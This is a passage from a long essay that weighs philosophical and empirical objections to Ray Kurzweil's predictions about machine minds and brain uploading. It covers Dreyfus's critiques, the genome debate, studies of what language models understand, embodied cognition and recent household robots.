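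This describes well how skill feels, but it is weak evidence about how the brain produces skill. People also speak grammatically without being aware of any rules, but many linguists think the brain follows rules when they do. Dreyfus's better argument concerned what happens when someone tries to write the rules down.

### Knowing what matters

When a robot moves a cup of tea from a table to a shelf, the location of both the cup and the tea changes, but the cup's colour and the date don't. A program that keeps a description of the world has to work out which facts to update and which to leave alone, a difficulty known as the frame problem. Checking everything isn't practical, because a million facts form about 500 billion pairs that might affect each other.

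Marvin Minsky, who ran the MIT laboratory, thought a few million facts would give a computer common sense. Dreyfus replied that the difficulty was getting the program to pick out which facts were relevant in each situation, not storing them.

Minsky suggested giving the program descriptions of typical situations, which he called frames. A frame for a birthday party would list the facts that normally matter at one. But the program would first have to recognise that the situation was a birthday party. Dreyfus argued that it would need another frame for that, and another to select that frame, and so on without end.

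Researchers often avoided the problem by building artificial worlds in which they had decided beforehand what could matter. Dreyfus made the same complaint about Pengi, a program that Phil Agre and David Chapman wrote partly in response to one of his lectures on Heidegger. Pengi played a video game in which penguins kick blocks of ice. It responded directly to threats and opportunities in the game, but its programmers had fixed the responses, and it learned nothing.

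The regress of frames is a serious objection to programs that reason from explicit facts, but it doesn't apply to a machine that has learned to recognise a party as directly as people recognise a face. Dreyfus thought people recognise situations in roughly this way, so his argument doesn't rule out a computer that does the same.

It also doesn't rule out Kurzweil's plan to simulate the brain. A program that simulates a river applies equations to small volumes of water, although nobody thinks the river is solving equations. A program that simulates a brain would likewise apply rules to neurons, and the person's thoughts wouldn't have to follow any rules.

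Kurzweil has some evidence that electronics can do what a neuron does. In his 2001 essay, he described an experiment in San Diego in which researchers connected artificial neurons to living ones from spiny lobsters. The mixed network behaved much like one made only of living neurons, with a period of chaotic activity followed by a stable pattern. Neurons also use continuously varying signals, which most computers don't, but Kurzweil points out that a digital computer can imitate these with thousands of extra transistors. The experiment supports his view of single neurons in a small circuit, but it can't show that a hundred billion neurons do nothing else that matters.

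### First steps

Hubert Dreyfus also thought AI researchers were bad at judging how far they had come. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had called their mistake the first-step fallacy, the belief that an early success must be a step towards the final goal. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

One of Dreyfus's examples was Cog, a humanoid robot that the engineer Rodney Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett set out to build after Brooks succeeded with insect-like machines. Cog was supposed to speak, handle objects and explore. Dreyfus reported that it met none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett told him that they had been making progress, but more slowly than expected, and blamed a shortage of graduate students.

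By 2012 Dreyfus was making the same criticism of people who expected the Singularity. Kurzweil is vulnerable to it because in 2005 he cited working models of a couple of dozen brain regions as evidence that models of the several hundred others would follow. That inference is reasonable if the remaining regions work on similar principles, but if the regions behind planning or language work differently, the existing models may be a poor guide to how long the rest will take.

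But some first steps do lead to further progress. The Wright brothers' first powered flight covered 37 metres, and a sceptic could have told the monkey joke about it. Engineers had reason to expect longer flights, because they understood roughly why the aeroplane flew and could see how to improve it. The fallacy is to assume, without such a reason, that a method will extend to harder problems. Dreyfus went further and said there was no reason to think that AI was possible. He said this in the year that a neural network from the University of Toronto won the main image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for its nearest rival.

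### Three hundred million recognisers

Kurzweil agrees with Dreyfus that people don't think mainly by applying rules to facts. He holds that they think by recognising patterns, and in *How to Create a Mind* (2012) he proposed a mechanism. Colin McGinn, a philosopher then at the University of Miami, reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books, and Berfrois' *Mind Out* reprints his summary of the theory. It works like this:

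1. The neocortex, the wrinkled outer layer of the brain, contains about 300 million small circuits, each of which recognises one pattern.
2. The circuits form a hierarchy. Some respond to a horizontal bar or a slanting line. Their signals go to a circuit for the letter A, whose signal goes in turn to a circuit for the word APPLE.
3. Some features count for more than others, so a circuit can respond to a smudged letter or a face in shadow.
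4. Signals also travel downwards. After APPL, the circuit for E needs less evidence than usual before it responds.
5. The circuits start out knowing almost nothing, and repeated experience organises them.
6. All regions of the neocortex work in the same way, which is why one region can sometimes take over from another after an injury.

Prospect's *Delusions of a “besotted technophile”* (2013) gives each circuit about 100 neurons. That implies 30 billion neurons in the neocortex, but a careful count in 2009 found only about 16 billion in the whole cerebral cortex. That would be enough for about 160 million circuits, roughly half as many as the theory proposes, but the theory would work much the same with that number.

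Kurzweil relies heavily on thought experiments. For example, he asks readers to recite the alphabet backwards and concludes from the difficulty that memories are stored in order. That is a fair conclusion about the alphabet, which nearly everyone learns in one direction, but it's much less clear that memories of a kitchen or a friend are stored in order.

Several reviewers complained that the theory wasn't new. The psychologist Gary Marcus compared it to the neocognitron, a layered model of vision from 1980, and to the more recent work of the inventor Jeff Hawkins. Ari Schulman, quoted in The New Atlantis, called it "only a minor variation" on ideas that Kurzweil had used decades earlier to build text-recognition systems. McGinn and Prospect both noticed how closely the theory resembled Kurzweil's own products. These similarities are a reason to ask whether he found pattern recognition everywhere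 because he knew it best, though they don't make the theory false.

The lack of evidence is a more serious problem. Marcus wanted to see a working computer model, and pointed out that people had already programmed many machines in similar ways, often with poor results. The computer scientist Simson Garfinkel said Kurzweil's proposal wasn't a theory because it couldn't be tested. He reduced the plan for building a mind to "build something that can learn, then give it stuff to learn".

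McGinn objected that recognising patterns is part of perception, and that a mind also imagines, calculates, makes decisions, feels pain and has moods. Kurzweil's theory can cover some of these, since a mathematician often sees that a problem resembles an earlier one. Pain is harder to cover, because someone can recognise the signs of a toothache without having one.

### Who does the recognising?

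McGinn's other objection is that Kurzweil assumes what he is trying to explain. Kurzweil writes that a neuron "shouts" when it "sees" its pattern. McGinn thinks only a conscious being can see or recognise anything, so explaining the mind as a set of recognisers puts little people inside the head. Philosophers call this the homunculus fallacy. Prospect's reviewer made much the same complaint, and added that Kurzweil seemed barely aware of how much philosophers had criticised the idea that the mind is a computation.

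The Cambridge neuroscientist Joe Herbert, in a letter to The New York Review of Books, agreed with the review's attack on the book but defended Kurzweil's language, arguing that groups of neurons really do recognise and understand things. He held that the brain generates the mind "as wings enable flight". In his view, the brain processes information whenever one cell's signal changes what another cell does, even if scientists can't decode the signal, just as a conversation in Polish contains information even though he can't understand it.

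McGinn used both examples to argue against Kurzweil. Wings enable a bird to fly, he replied, but the bird does the flying. A conversation in Polish contains information because somebody understands Polish. Neurons let people think, he argued, but it is a mistake to say that the neurons themselves are thinking.

Part of this dispute is about words. Kurzweil could replace "recognises" with "fires more when the input contains a certain pattern" throughout his book without changing the mechanism he proposes. In a well-known defence of theories like this one, Dennett argued that little people in the head explain nothing if each is as clever as the whole person, but can explain a good deal if each has a simpler job than the one above it and the simplest could be replaced by a switch. Kurzweil's hierarchy has this form, because a circuit that responds to a horizontal bar doesn't need to understand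 apples.

McGinn also grants that every mental act depends on activity in the brain. If neurons enable people to think, something else that did the same job might enable a machine to think. He would ask whether anyone is there to do the thinking, which is a question about consciousness. His argument doesn't rule out a machine that does all the work people do by thinking.

### A brain in 25 million bytes

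Even if Kurzweil's mechanism is roughly right, a brain might still be too complicated to rebuild. Kurzweil replies, as he did to Allen and Greaves, that the brain's design has to fit in the genome. In his 2001 essay, he put the genome at about a billion bytes, most of them redundant, and the brain's initial design at about a hundred million bytes, roughly the size of Microsoft Word.

By 2010 Kurzweil had reduced the estimate. The genome has three billion base pairs, the chemical letters of DNA. Each is one of four possibilities and so takes two bits, for a total of six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes. After compressing that and counting only the half he attributed to the brain, he arrived at 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code.

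The biologist P. Z. Myers was furious when he read a news report of this calculation. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, he argued that the genome contains a set of molecular tools and some conditions for using them, not the brain's design. The brain takes shape as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. Myers regards that process as the real program and the genome as only its data.

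His best example is RHEB, a protein 184 amino acids long that would take up about a dozen bytes in Kurzweil's compressed genome. RHEB helps control how cells grow and multiply. It activates one group of proteins and inhibits another. Biologists learned this by altering one protein at a time and measuring what happened to the rest, and they couldn't have worked it out from the sequence.

Two claims are easy to confuse here. One concerns how much information it takes to specify a newborn's brain. If I stands for the length of the shortest full description, given the laws of physics, then

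I(newborn brain) ≤ I(genome) + I(egg cell and womb) + I(chance events in development)

Kurzweil counts only the genome. Myers is right that the egg cell and chance events also shape the brain, but they may not undermine Kurzweil's argument. The genome specifies the egg cell's proteins too, and most chance events probably don't matter, since people whose brains differ in many small ways can all learn to talk.

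Myers is much more convincing against the other claim, that a short description makes the brain easy to rebuild. To get from the genome to a brain, a programmer would have to simulate all of development, one protein interaction after another. Myers predicted that by 2020 no computer would be able to derive all of an unknown protein's functions from its sequence. He was right, since AlphaFold predicted only the proteins' shapes.

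Kurzweil replied that Myers had misunderstood him. He said he had used the genome only to show that the brain's design has a manageable amount of complexity, and had never proposed building a brain from it. He expected engineers to learn the design by studying brains.

Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) raised another objection, that a brain needs experience to finish developing. The visual cortex requires visual stimulation, and the language areas require exposure to language, so development adds information that was never in the genome. Kurzweil had said the same in 2001, when he estimated that contact with the world multiplies the brain's complexity by more than ten million. His argument requires only that the structure present before learning starts be simple, so the disagreement is about how much of that structure depends on early experience.

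Language models illustrate Kurzweil's point. The programmer Andrej Karpathy published about 600 lines of code that can train a version of GPT-2, an early language model, with 124 million adjustable numbers. This short code and a great deal of text produce a model far more complicated than the code itself. But the example also supports Myers. The code runs only on top of large software libraries, much as a genome works only inside a cell, and someone who read every line would still not know how the trained model completes a sentence.

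### Learning without rules

Neural networks are almost as old as the programs Dreyfus criticised. In the 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a simple network that learned to sort patterns by adjusting the strengths of its connections. He thought it was easier to build a system that could learn an ability than to specify the ability in advance. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe how Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert then helped to end this line of research. Minsky and Papert proved that single-layer networks couldn't compute some simple things, such as whether the number of dots in an image was odd or even, and suggested without proof that adding layers wouldn't help.

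Adding layers did help. In a modern network, training works backwards from each error to find how much every connection contributed to it, then changes each one slightly to make the error smaller. Through these changes, a network can learn what a cat looks like or when to use the past tense without anyone writing down the rules.

Dreyfus was therefore right that explicit rules were the wrong way to reproduce everyday understanding, and he deserves credit for saying so when most of the field disagreed. The brothers had also criticised AI researchers for treating pattern recognition as separate from thinking and less important, a criticism close to Kurzweil's view. Dreyfus still doubted that networks would generalise as people do unless they had human needs and a human body.

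Modern networks also weaken his argument about relevance. Most language models use attention: for each word, the network calculates a weight for every earlier word in the text, which sets how much that earlier word affects the result. To continue sensibly after "The jug won't fit in the cupboard because it's too tall," a model has to connect "tall" with the jug. If the last word were "low", the model would have to connect that word with the cupboard. Training sets the numbers that produce the weights, so no programmer has to supply a frame for jugs and cupboards, and there is no regress. But attention only covers what is already in the text, and a robot in a kitchen also has to find out what is relevant around it.

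Kurzweil was right that a machine could get very far by learning patterns from examples, but wrong that the designs would come from scanned brains. In *How to Create a Mind* he was unimpressed by neural networks and preferred hidden Markov models, a statistical method that had worked well for him in speech recognition. Neural networks replaced that method in speech recognition within a few years. Garfinkel's joke about building something that can learn and giving it stuff to learn is a fair summary of what worked.

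### Do the networks understand?

A network that gives the right answer may have learned how the subject works or just which words usually follow which. Researchers have tried to tell these apart by looking inside networks and giving them unusual problems.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from millions of random games of Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. The model never saw a board or the rules, yet more than 99.9 per cent of the moves it proposed were legal. The researchers could work out the state of each square from the model's internal activity, with an error rate below 2 per cent. When they altered that activity to flip a disc, the model's proposed moves changed to suit the altered board. This is strong evidence that the model had learned something like a map of the game,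 since a model that had only memorised common sequences would not have responded that way.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less favourable result in 2024, when they trained models on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models gave valid directions almost every time. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from one model's answers, it contained streets that don't exist, some running over the top of others. When they forced detours on about 1 per cent of turns, the success rate fell from nearly 100 per cent to about two-thirds. Models trained on random routes had more accurate maps than models trained on efficient ones. A model trained only on efficient routes can give good directions without learning the streets those routes avoid. This fits the Othello result, because Li's games were random too.

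Larger models show the same mixture. Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had moved thirteen places in the alphabet. It succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely English sentence and 13 per cent when the answer was an unlikely string of words. The procedure is the same in both cases, so a person who understood it would do about equally well on both.

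In 2024, researchers at Apple tested whether language models could ignore irrelevant information. They took school arithmetic problems and added an irrelevant sentence, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five kiwis. Accuracy fell by 65 per cent for the worst model and by about 17 points for o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. The result fits Dreyfus's objection, but the researchers didn't give the same questions to people, and irrelevant details confuse schoolchildren too.

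These experiments used models that are at least two years old, and newer ones do much better on problems of this kind. The gold-medal scores at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad are hard to explain as memorisation, because the organisers set new problems every year. Still, the taxi experiment shows why a high score on familiar cases can mislead. Kurzweil's later predictions depend on how machines handle unfamiliar cases, because machines that take over scientific research will spend much of their time on questions nobody has answered.

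## Does intelligence need a body?

The networks in these experiments learned from text, routes and lists of moves. Children also learn by grabbing things, dropping them and falling over, and several of Kurzweil's critics think that a machine without a body can't have a mind like ours. The objection can mean three different things:

1. Human understanding comes from living in a body, so a machine without one can't acquire it.
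2. What the body does is part of thinking, and not just a help to it.
3. Only a living thing, which makes and maintains itself, can have a mind.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. Someone who learned to count on her fingers can later count without them, and a robot that learned exactly as children do still wouldn't be alive. People often discuss all three claims under the name "embodied cognition". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* describes this as a research programme with no clear defining feature except the belief that scientists who treat the mind as a computer have neglected the body.

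Kurzweil hasn't entirely neglected the body. In his 2001 essay, he observed that many of our goals, perhaps most, concern our bodies, which we want to feed, protect and make attractive. He concluded that anyone who moves a human mind into a computer should give it a body, because "a disembodied mind will quickly get depressed". Nanotechnology might build the new body atom by atom, or the mind might have a virtual body in a virtual world. People who only connect their brains to machines would keep the bodies they have.

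### Knowledge that nobody writes down

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Mitchell Kapor (2002) defended his side of the Turing test bet by arguing that people learn mainly from experience and that book learning is only a layer on top. He argued that most of what they know about moving, perceiving and feeling is tacit, so they can't fully put it into words. Kurzweil expected machines to get their knowledge by reading scanned books. Kapor replied that tacit knowledge isn't in the books, so a judge could expose the machine by asking about ordinary human experience. He could imagine a computer winning *Jeopardy!*, a quiz show that mostly tests stored facts, and IBM's Watson did so in 2011.

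The cognitive scientist Robert French had made a similar argument in 1990, using questions whose answers can't be looked up in a book. A judge might ask how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, or how good dry leaves are as a hiding place. People tend to give similar answers without quite knowing why. French thought a machine could match them only if it had experienced the world as people do.

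In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) called the point about book learning Kapor's most compelling argument. He answered that machines would have bodies too, both real and virtual. They would learn by dealing with people directly and by observing a huge amount of human interaction over the web.

This is a good answer if machines do need experience, because it would give them some. But language models got much further without experience than either man expected. The models that fooled judges in the five-minute Turing tests had never had a body. Kapor assumed that a machine can't learn something from text unless someone states it there. But writers convey far more than they state. For example, few explain that a full cup spills easily, but many describe people carrying one slowly across a room.

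### What blind people know about seeing

People blind from birth can help test how much language teaches about an experience they have never had. In the 1980s the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl of about three. When they asked her to look up, she raised her hands and kept her head still, whereas sighted children in blindfolds tilted their heads back. Told to touch an object but not look at it, she tapped or stroked it. When they then said she could look, she explored it all over with her hands. She had worked out that looking is a way of examining things and had adapted the word to touch.

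In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 adults blind from birth and two groups of sighted adults to order animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups agreed substantially on everything except colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to describe in words, so if blind people had simply memorised descriptions, they should have known colour best. The pattern of their answers suggested that they instead reasoned from what kind of animal each one was and where it lived.

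That is strong evidence that people can understand a good deal about appearances without seeing them. It is weaker evidence about machines, because a blind person has touched animals, walked around and felt the cold. Early language models are a harder test because they had no senses at all.

In 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues tested how closely models from OpenAI and Google match people's ratings of words. They used two large collections of ratings, in which thousands of people had scored words on qualities such as how pleasant they are, how strongly they involve smell, and how much they involve moving the legs. The researchers asked the models for the same ratings and compared the results for about 4,400 concepts. The models matched people best on qualities that don't depend on the senses or movement, less well on sensory qualities, and worst on qualities to do with movement. Models that had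 also trained on images came closer to people on visual qualities.

These results support Kapor's view of where the gaps would be, but also Kurzweil's view of how to fill them, since adding a sense helped with the qualities connected to that sense. The method is limited because a model can understand a word and still use a rating scale differently from people. Language can also convey more about the senses than one might guess. When Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge how similar pairs of colours were, giving it only the codes web designers use for them, its answers reproduced the colour wheel.

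The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson have a different argument for the importance of the body, which is that people understand abstract things through metaphors that come from bodily experience. In their view, people say that prices rise and spirits sink because they stand upright in gravity, and a spherical creature that floated in space might find "up" hard to understand. This may well explain how human languages got these metaphors. But a machine can still learn from text that rising prices are higher prices, much as people who have never sailed learn what "learning the ropes" means.

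### The kittens in the carousel

In the best-known experiment on learning through movement, Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) raised pairs of kittens in darkness, except for three hours a day inside a striped drum. One kitten walked around in a harness attached to one end of a bar. The other sat in a gondola at the opposite end, which moved whenever the first kitten did. The two kittens saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw.

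After about ten days, Held and Hein put each kitten on a narrow platform with a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other, both under glass. The eight walkers in the main group stepped down on the shallow side every time. The riders chose a side more or less at random. They also failed to stretch out their paws when the experimenters lowered them towards a table.

The experiment suggests that kittens learn to guide their movements by sight through moving, but it doesn't show that a mind needs movement to understand anything. The riders behaved normally after two days of running around in the light, so they could quickly make up whatever they had missed. Richard Walk and colleagues later reported that kittens that couldn't walk around still learned to judge depth if they had moving toy cars to watch, so attention may have mattered as much as movement.

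None of this is a serious problem for Kurzweil. If machines do need to learn by moving, his answer is to let them move. A virtual body might even be enough. The walking kitten, unlike the rider, had a connection between its movements and what it saw next, and a simulator can supply that connection.

### Is the body part of thinking?

The claim that bodily activity is part of thinking is about what people do after they have learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of children working out a quarter of eight, who do better when they can move pieces of a pie than when they can only look at them. Critics reply that something can help a person think without being part of the thinking, just as coffee may help a mathematician finish a proof.

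Catching a ball is a more convincing example. A fielder could catch one by working out where it will land and running there, which would be a calculation followed by a movement. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman noticed an easier way. Suppose a ball is flying straight towards a fielder who is standing exactly where it will land. Let T be its total time in the air, v its horizontal speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. Ignoring air resistance and the fielder's height, at time t

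height of the ball = (g/2) × t(T − t)

distance from the fielder = v(T − t)

The fielder looks up at an angle α whose tangent is the height divided by the distance. The factor (T − t) cancels, which leaves

tan α = gt/2v

For a fielder in the right place, tan α grows at a constant rate. The growth speeds up if the ball will land behind the fielder and slows down if it will fall short. A fielder who runs so that the growth stays constant will end up where the ball comes down, without ever working out where that is.

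Running is part of how the fielder solves the problem, because it changes the angle the fielder is trying to control. Raôul Oudejans and colleagues found in 1996 that people were better at judging whether they could catch a ball if they could start running than if they had to stand still, which Chapman's rule would explain.

Kurzweil used the same example in ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat* (2002), an online discussion hosted by a society of intelligent-design supporters. He said that a child catches a ball by drawing on her experience of how such paths usually continue, not by solving differential equations, even unconsciously. His account places the work in her brain, while Chapman's divides it between her brain and her legs, but an engineer could build either method into a robot with a camera and wheels.

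### Robots without a plan

Rodney Brooks built robots on this principle at MIT in the 1980s. Most robots of the time used their sensors to build a detailed internal model of the room and planned a route through it before moving. Brooks connected sensing directly to action in layers. In one robot, the lowest layer steered away from obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Each layer worked without waiting for the ones above it.

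His student Jonathan Connell built a robot called Herbert, which collected empty drink cans from people's desks. Herbert had no overall plan for picking up a can. When its wheels had stopped in front of one, the arm reached out. When something broke a beam of light between the fingers, the hand closed. The can set off each step, so the robot didn't need a record of how far it had got, in keeping with Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model.

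People often took Brooks to mean that intelligence needs no internal models. *Intelligence without Representation*, a later history that borrows the title of his most famous paper, quotes his denial. He rejected explicit goals and the traditional descriptions that AI programs used, but allowed for "representations which are partial models of the world". That position is more plausible, because planning next week's shopping requires thinking about things that aren't there, although a can-collecting robot may not need to remember anything about the room.

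Brooks also thought AI researchers should build mobile robots. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disagreed, arguing in *Intelligence without Robots* that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for AI research. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, in which a program can act and see the results, and experiments there cost much less. This suggestion has worked well. AI agents that write software now open files, run programs and read the error messages. They learn from the consequences of what they do, as the walking kitten did, but in a software environment.

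### How much of this can a computer copy?

*The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, did more than any other book to make embodied cognition popular. They argued that an animal's senses and actions together determine what kind of world it lives in, and that perceiving isn't building an inner picture of a world that is the same for every creature. Their main example was colour. Human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor and pigeons' eyes have at least four, so pigeons can distinguish lights that look identical to us. A light has the same physical make-up whoever looks at it, but which colours look alike depends on the animal.

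If this is right, a scan of someone's brain would leave out part of that person's mind. Kurzweil's reply is to supply a body as well, which partly answers the objection. A detailed simulation could include what the body contributes to catching a ball or counting with pie pieces. But the simulation would need the right kind of body, since a mind that had learned to use human hands might be nearly helpless in a swarm of nanobots.

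Some supporters of embodied cognition would still object, because they deny that thinking is any kind of computation. The philosopher Tim van Gelder compared the mind to the governor on a steam engine, a device with two heavy balls on spinning arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down again. The governor keeps the speed steady without calculating anything. But a computer can sometimes do the work of a device that doesn't compute. Engineers have long since replaced governors with electronic controllers, which do calculate and do the job just as well.

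Some philosophers think the mind extends beyond the brain, which may make Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines sound less strange. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that tools and other people can be parts of the system that does a person's thinking. If a notebook can be part of someone's mind, it's hard to see why a computer in the cloud couldn't be.

One famous piece of evidence for embodied cognition has also failed. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense and to answer by moving a hand towards or away from the body. People answered faster when the movement matched the sentence, for example when they moved the hand towards themselves after reading that someone had given them a pen. This seemed to show that the brain prepares movements to understand language. In 2022, 18 laboratories repeated a version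 of the experiment under a plan they had published beforehand, with Glenberg and Kaschak taking part. None found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was almost exactly zero.

The failure doesn't affect the example of Chapman's fielder, who changes the problem by moving. But it makes it less likely that understanding a sentence about a pen depends on preparing to move a hand, and Kurzweil's machines have to do something much closer to understanding sentences than to catching a ball.

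### Can anyone copy a chemical organ?

Thomas Ray, a zoologist, wrote Tierra, a program in which small programs copied themselves, mutated and competed for computer time. In *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy*, he argued that the brain is a chemical organ that nobody could copy into a computer, because its material behaves so differently from a computer's. He asked how anyone would copy a molecule of serotonin into silicon.

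Kurzweil wrote that much of a neuron's structure exists only to keep the cell alive and doesn't directly handle information. Ray replied that the two functions can't be separated. The membrane that holds a neuron together is also the surface along which its signals travel. The blood that feeds the brain also delivers hormones, which affect how the brain processes information. Kapor had made a similar point, that hormones regulate emotion and therefore a great deal of thinking.

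Kurzweil told Kapor that the hormone system is far simpler than the brain and carries very little information. Even if he's right, hormones could still be hard to simulate, because a simple signal can have complicated effects. A fire alarm has only two states, but anyone simulating a building would need to know what every person in it does when the alarm goes off. Similarly, researchers would have to learn how each kind of neuron responds to each hormone.

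Ray is right that one structure can do two jobs, but it may still be possible to model one job without the other. A road carries traffic and drains rainwater, and a planner can usually model the traffic without the rain. In 2001 Kurzweil cited integrated circuits that Ted Berger and colleagues had built to reproduce the signals of neurons, including clusters of hundreds of neurons. Such circuits contain no serotonin. They only have to produce the same outputs as the neurons, which researchers can check.

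Ray came close to accepting this. He wrote that a metallic version could work the same way if engineers abstracted the functions from the living tissue and found new devices to perform them, but that this would require a deep understanding of the brain and many inventions. So his argument shows that copying a brain would be very hard, rather than impossible. It does weaken Kurzweil's suggestion that engineers could copy a brain without understanding all of it. Kurzweil was more careful in his 2001 essay, where he wrote that they would need to understand the local processes but not necessarily the higher-level ones.

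Ray also predicted that any intelligence that arose in computers would be as different from ours as the two materials are from each other. He compared the attempt to copy brains to early cinema, when directors filmed plays by putting a camera in front of a stage. To make the same point, he imagined a world of metal robots who had never encountered life. One of them brings in a flask of water, methane and ammonia and asks whether they could build a computer from it. The robots might think of molecular switches, but never of neurons.

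Ray was about half right. Language models learned from human writing and can sound much like people, which he didn't foresee, but their mixture of strengths and weaknesses is unlike any person's. He hoped to get a truly digital intelligence by letting programs evolve in a kind of nature reserve spread across many computers. He admitted that the creatures in such experiments had never had more than a few thousand bits of genetic information, and training on human text succeeded first.

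This objection matters less to Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 than to uploading. An intelligence unlike ours could still do scientific research, and Thomas Ray thought Kurzweil would be content with any route to machines more intelligent than people. But an uploaded person has to think like the original.

### Does a mind have to be alive?

Thompson took the argument further in *Mind in Life* (2007), which claims that life and mind have the same basic organisation. A living cell continually makes the molecules it consists of, including those of the membrane that holds it together. If it stops doing this, it falls apart. Varela and his teacher Humberto Maturana called this self-production autopoiesis.

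A bacterium swimming towards sugar shows why Thompson thinks self-production matters for the mind. Sugar is a molecule that becomes food only because something needs it to stay alive. The bacterium's need makes some things in its surroundings good for it and others bad, and Thompson regards this as the simplest form of mind. A thermostat has a target temperature only because a person chose one, and nothing bad happens to the thermostat if the room stays cold.

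Thomas Fuchs, a psychiatrist and philosopher at Heidelberg, thinks of the brain as an organ through which a living person deals with the world, not as a computer that contains the person. The brain and the rest of the body constantly regulate each other, and Fuchs believes that hunger, tiredness and ease come from this exchange. He argues that such feelings underlie all our thinking and are why anything matters to us. On this view, a program could discuss hunger perfectly and still not care about anything.

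Giving an uploaded mind a body, as Kurzweil proposes, doesn't answer this claim. A virtual body could send the mind all the signals of hunger, but the mind would exist for as long as someone kept the computer running, whether or not it ate. The operator could also save a copy and restart it later. Programmers could give the mind something to lose by having the computer delete it if it didn't eat, but the mind still wouldn't be making or repairing the machine it ran on.

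The biochemist Michael Denton, best known as a critic of Darwinism, had raised a similar objection in *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2002), a book of essays on Kurzweil's ideas. Denton argued that the parts of an organism, unlike those of a machine, make and sustain one another. Ribosomes, for example, build the cell's proteins and are partly made of protein themselves, whereas a carburettor doesn't help to make its engine. Denton concluded that organisms aren't machines, and that success in building machines is no reason to expect artificial minds.

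Kurzweil accepted Denton's description of today's machines but thought engineers could adopt the principles of living things. He argued that machines could organise, repair and reproduce themselves, and in his own field of pattern recognition he already used methods that imitate evolution and the brain. This is a fairly good reply, because Denton doesn't show that only nature can produce such a system. But it applies only to machines that maintain themselves, so an uploaded mind on an ordinary computer would be no closer to being alive.

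In the 2002 discussion, Kurzweil also argued that there is no clear boundary between biology and technology. Nobody thinks that people with cochlear implants, or with brain implants for Parkinson's disease, are less than fully human. He saw no clear line between these first replacements and an artificial brain. But a series of gradual changes can still produce something very different from the original. People with implants also still have billions of living neurons, so their cases don't show what would happen to a mind without any.

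The main weakness of Thompson's and Fuchs's view is that it's hard to say why self-maintenance itself should matter for having a mind. Every mind we know of belongs to a living thing, but that thing also has neurons and an evolutionary history, and these might be what counts. If a bacterium has a mind because sugar matters to it, then "mind" means something much more basic than the ability to reason. A machine could lack a mind in this sense and still design better chips. Their view is therefore compatible with most of what Kurzweil predicts machines will do, but it casts doubt on his belief that they could be conscious and that an uploaded person could go on living.

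### Theorems and dishwashers

The record of AI so far is evidence against the view that intelligence has to start with a body. By 2026, models without bodies were solving open problems in mathematics and speeding up the work of the programmers who build them, while robots still struggled with housework.

In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home, with deliveries to start in 2026. Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* had tried it shortly before. The robot took five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher, and an employee in a virtual-reality headset was controlling it the whole time. Stern didn't see it do any job by itself, though 1X said it would do more as it learned.

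Robots that worked on their own were improving too. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a wheeled robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data. It often made mistakes, but it did better when it had been trained on more homes. At the end of 2025, researchers ran a contest with 50 household jobs in a realistic simulator. The winning program scored 26 per cent, including credit for partly finished jobs.

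In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, and very hard to give them the skills of a one-year-old in perception and movement. He argued that abstract reasoning had had very little time to evolve, while seeing and moving had evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Our brains are therefore so good at tasks like walking that we find them easy.

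Building an artificial body that can do what a human body does has turned out to be much harder than writing a program that can do mathematics. Kurzweil expected the opposite, writing in 2001 that recreating and enhancing our bodies would be easier than recreating our minds, and that it already had been. This is true of an artificial hip, which is simpler than a program that can do mathematics.

A shortage of data may explain much of the gap. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need more than 80,000 years to read that much without stopping. Physical Intelligence trained an early robot model on about 10,000 hours of recorded movement, which is a little over a year. People had already written the text, but somebody had to move a robot to record nearly every hour of movement.

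Virtual bodies can reduce the shortage, as Kurzweil might have hoped. Four-legged robots now learn to walk in simulators where thousands of virtual copies practise at once, and the resulting programs work on real robots. Walking suits this method because simulators can represent legs and hard ground quite accurately. Wet plates, tangled sheets and overfilled drawers are harder to simulate, so robots that handle them still need a lot of real-world practice, which is limited by how fast the robot can move.

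How much a body matters to the 2029 forecast depends on the standard used. A machine without hands could win Kurzweil his bet, but his later standard is the skill of the best people in each field, including fields that require manual skill, such as surgery and electrical work.

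## Could a machine be conscious?

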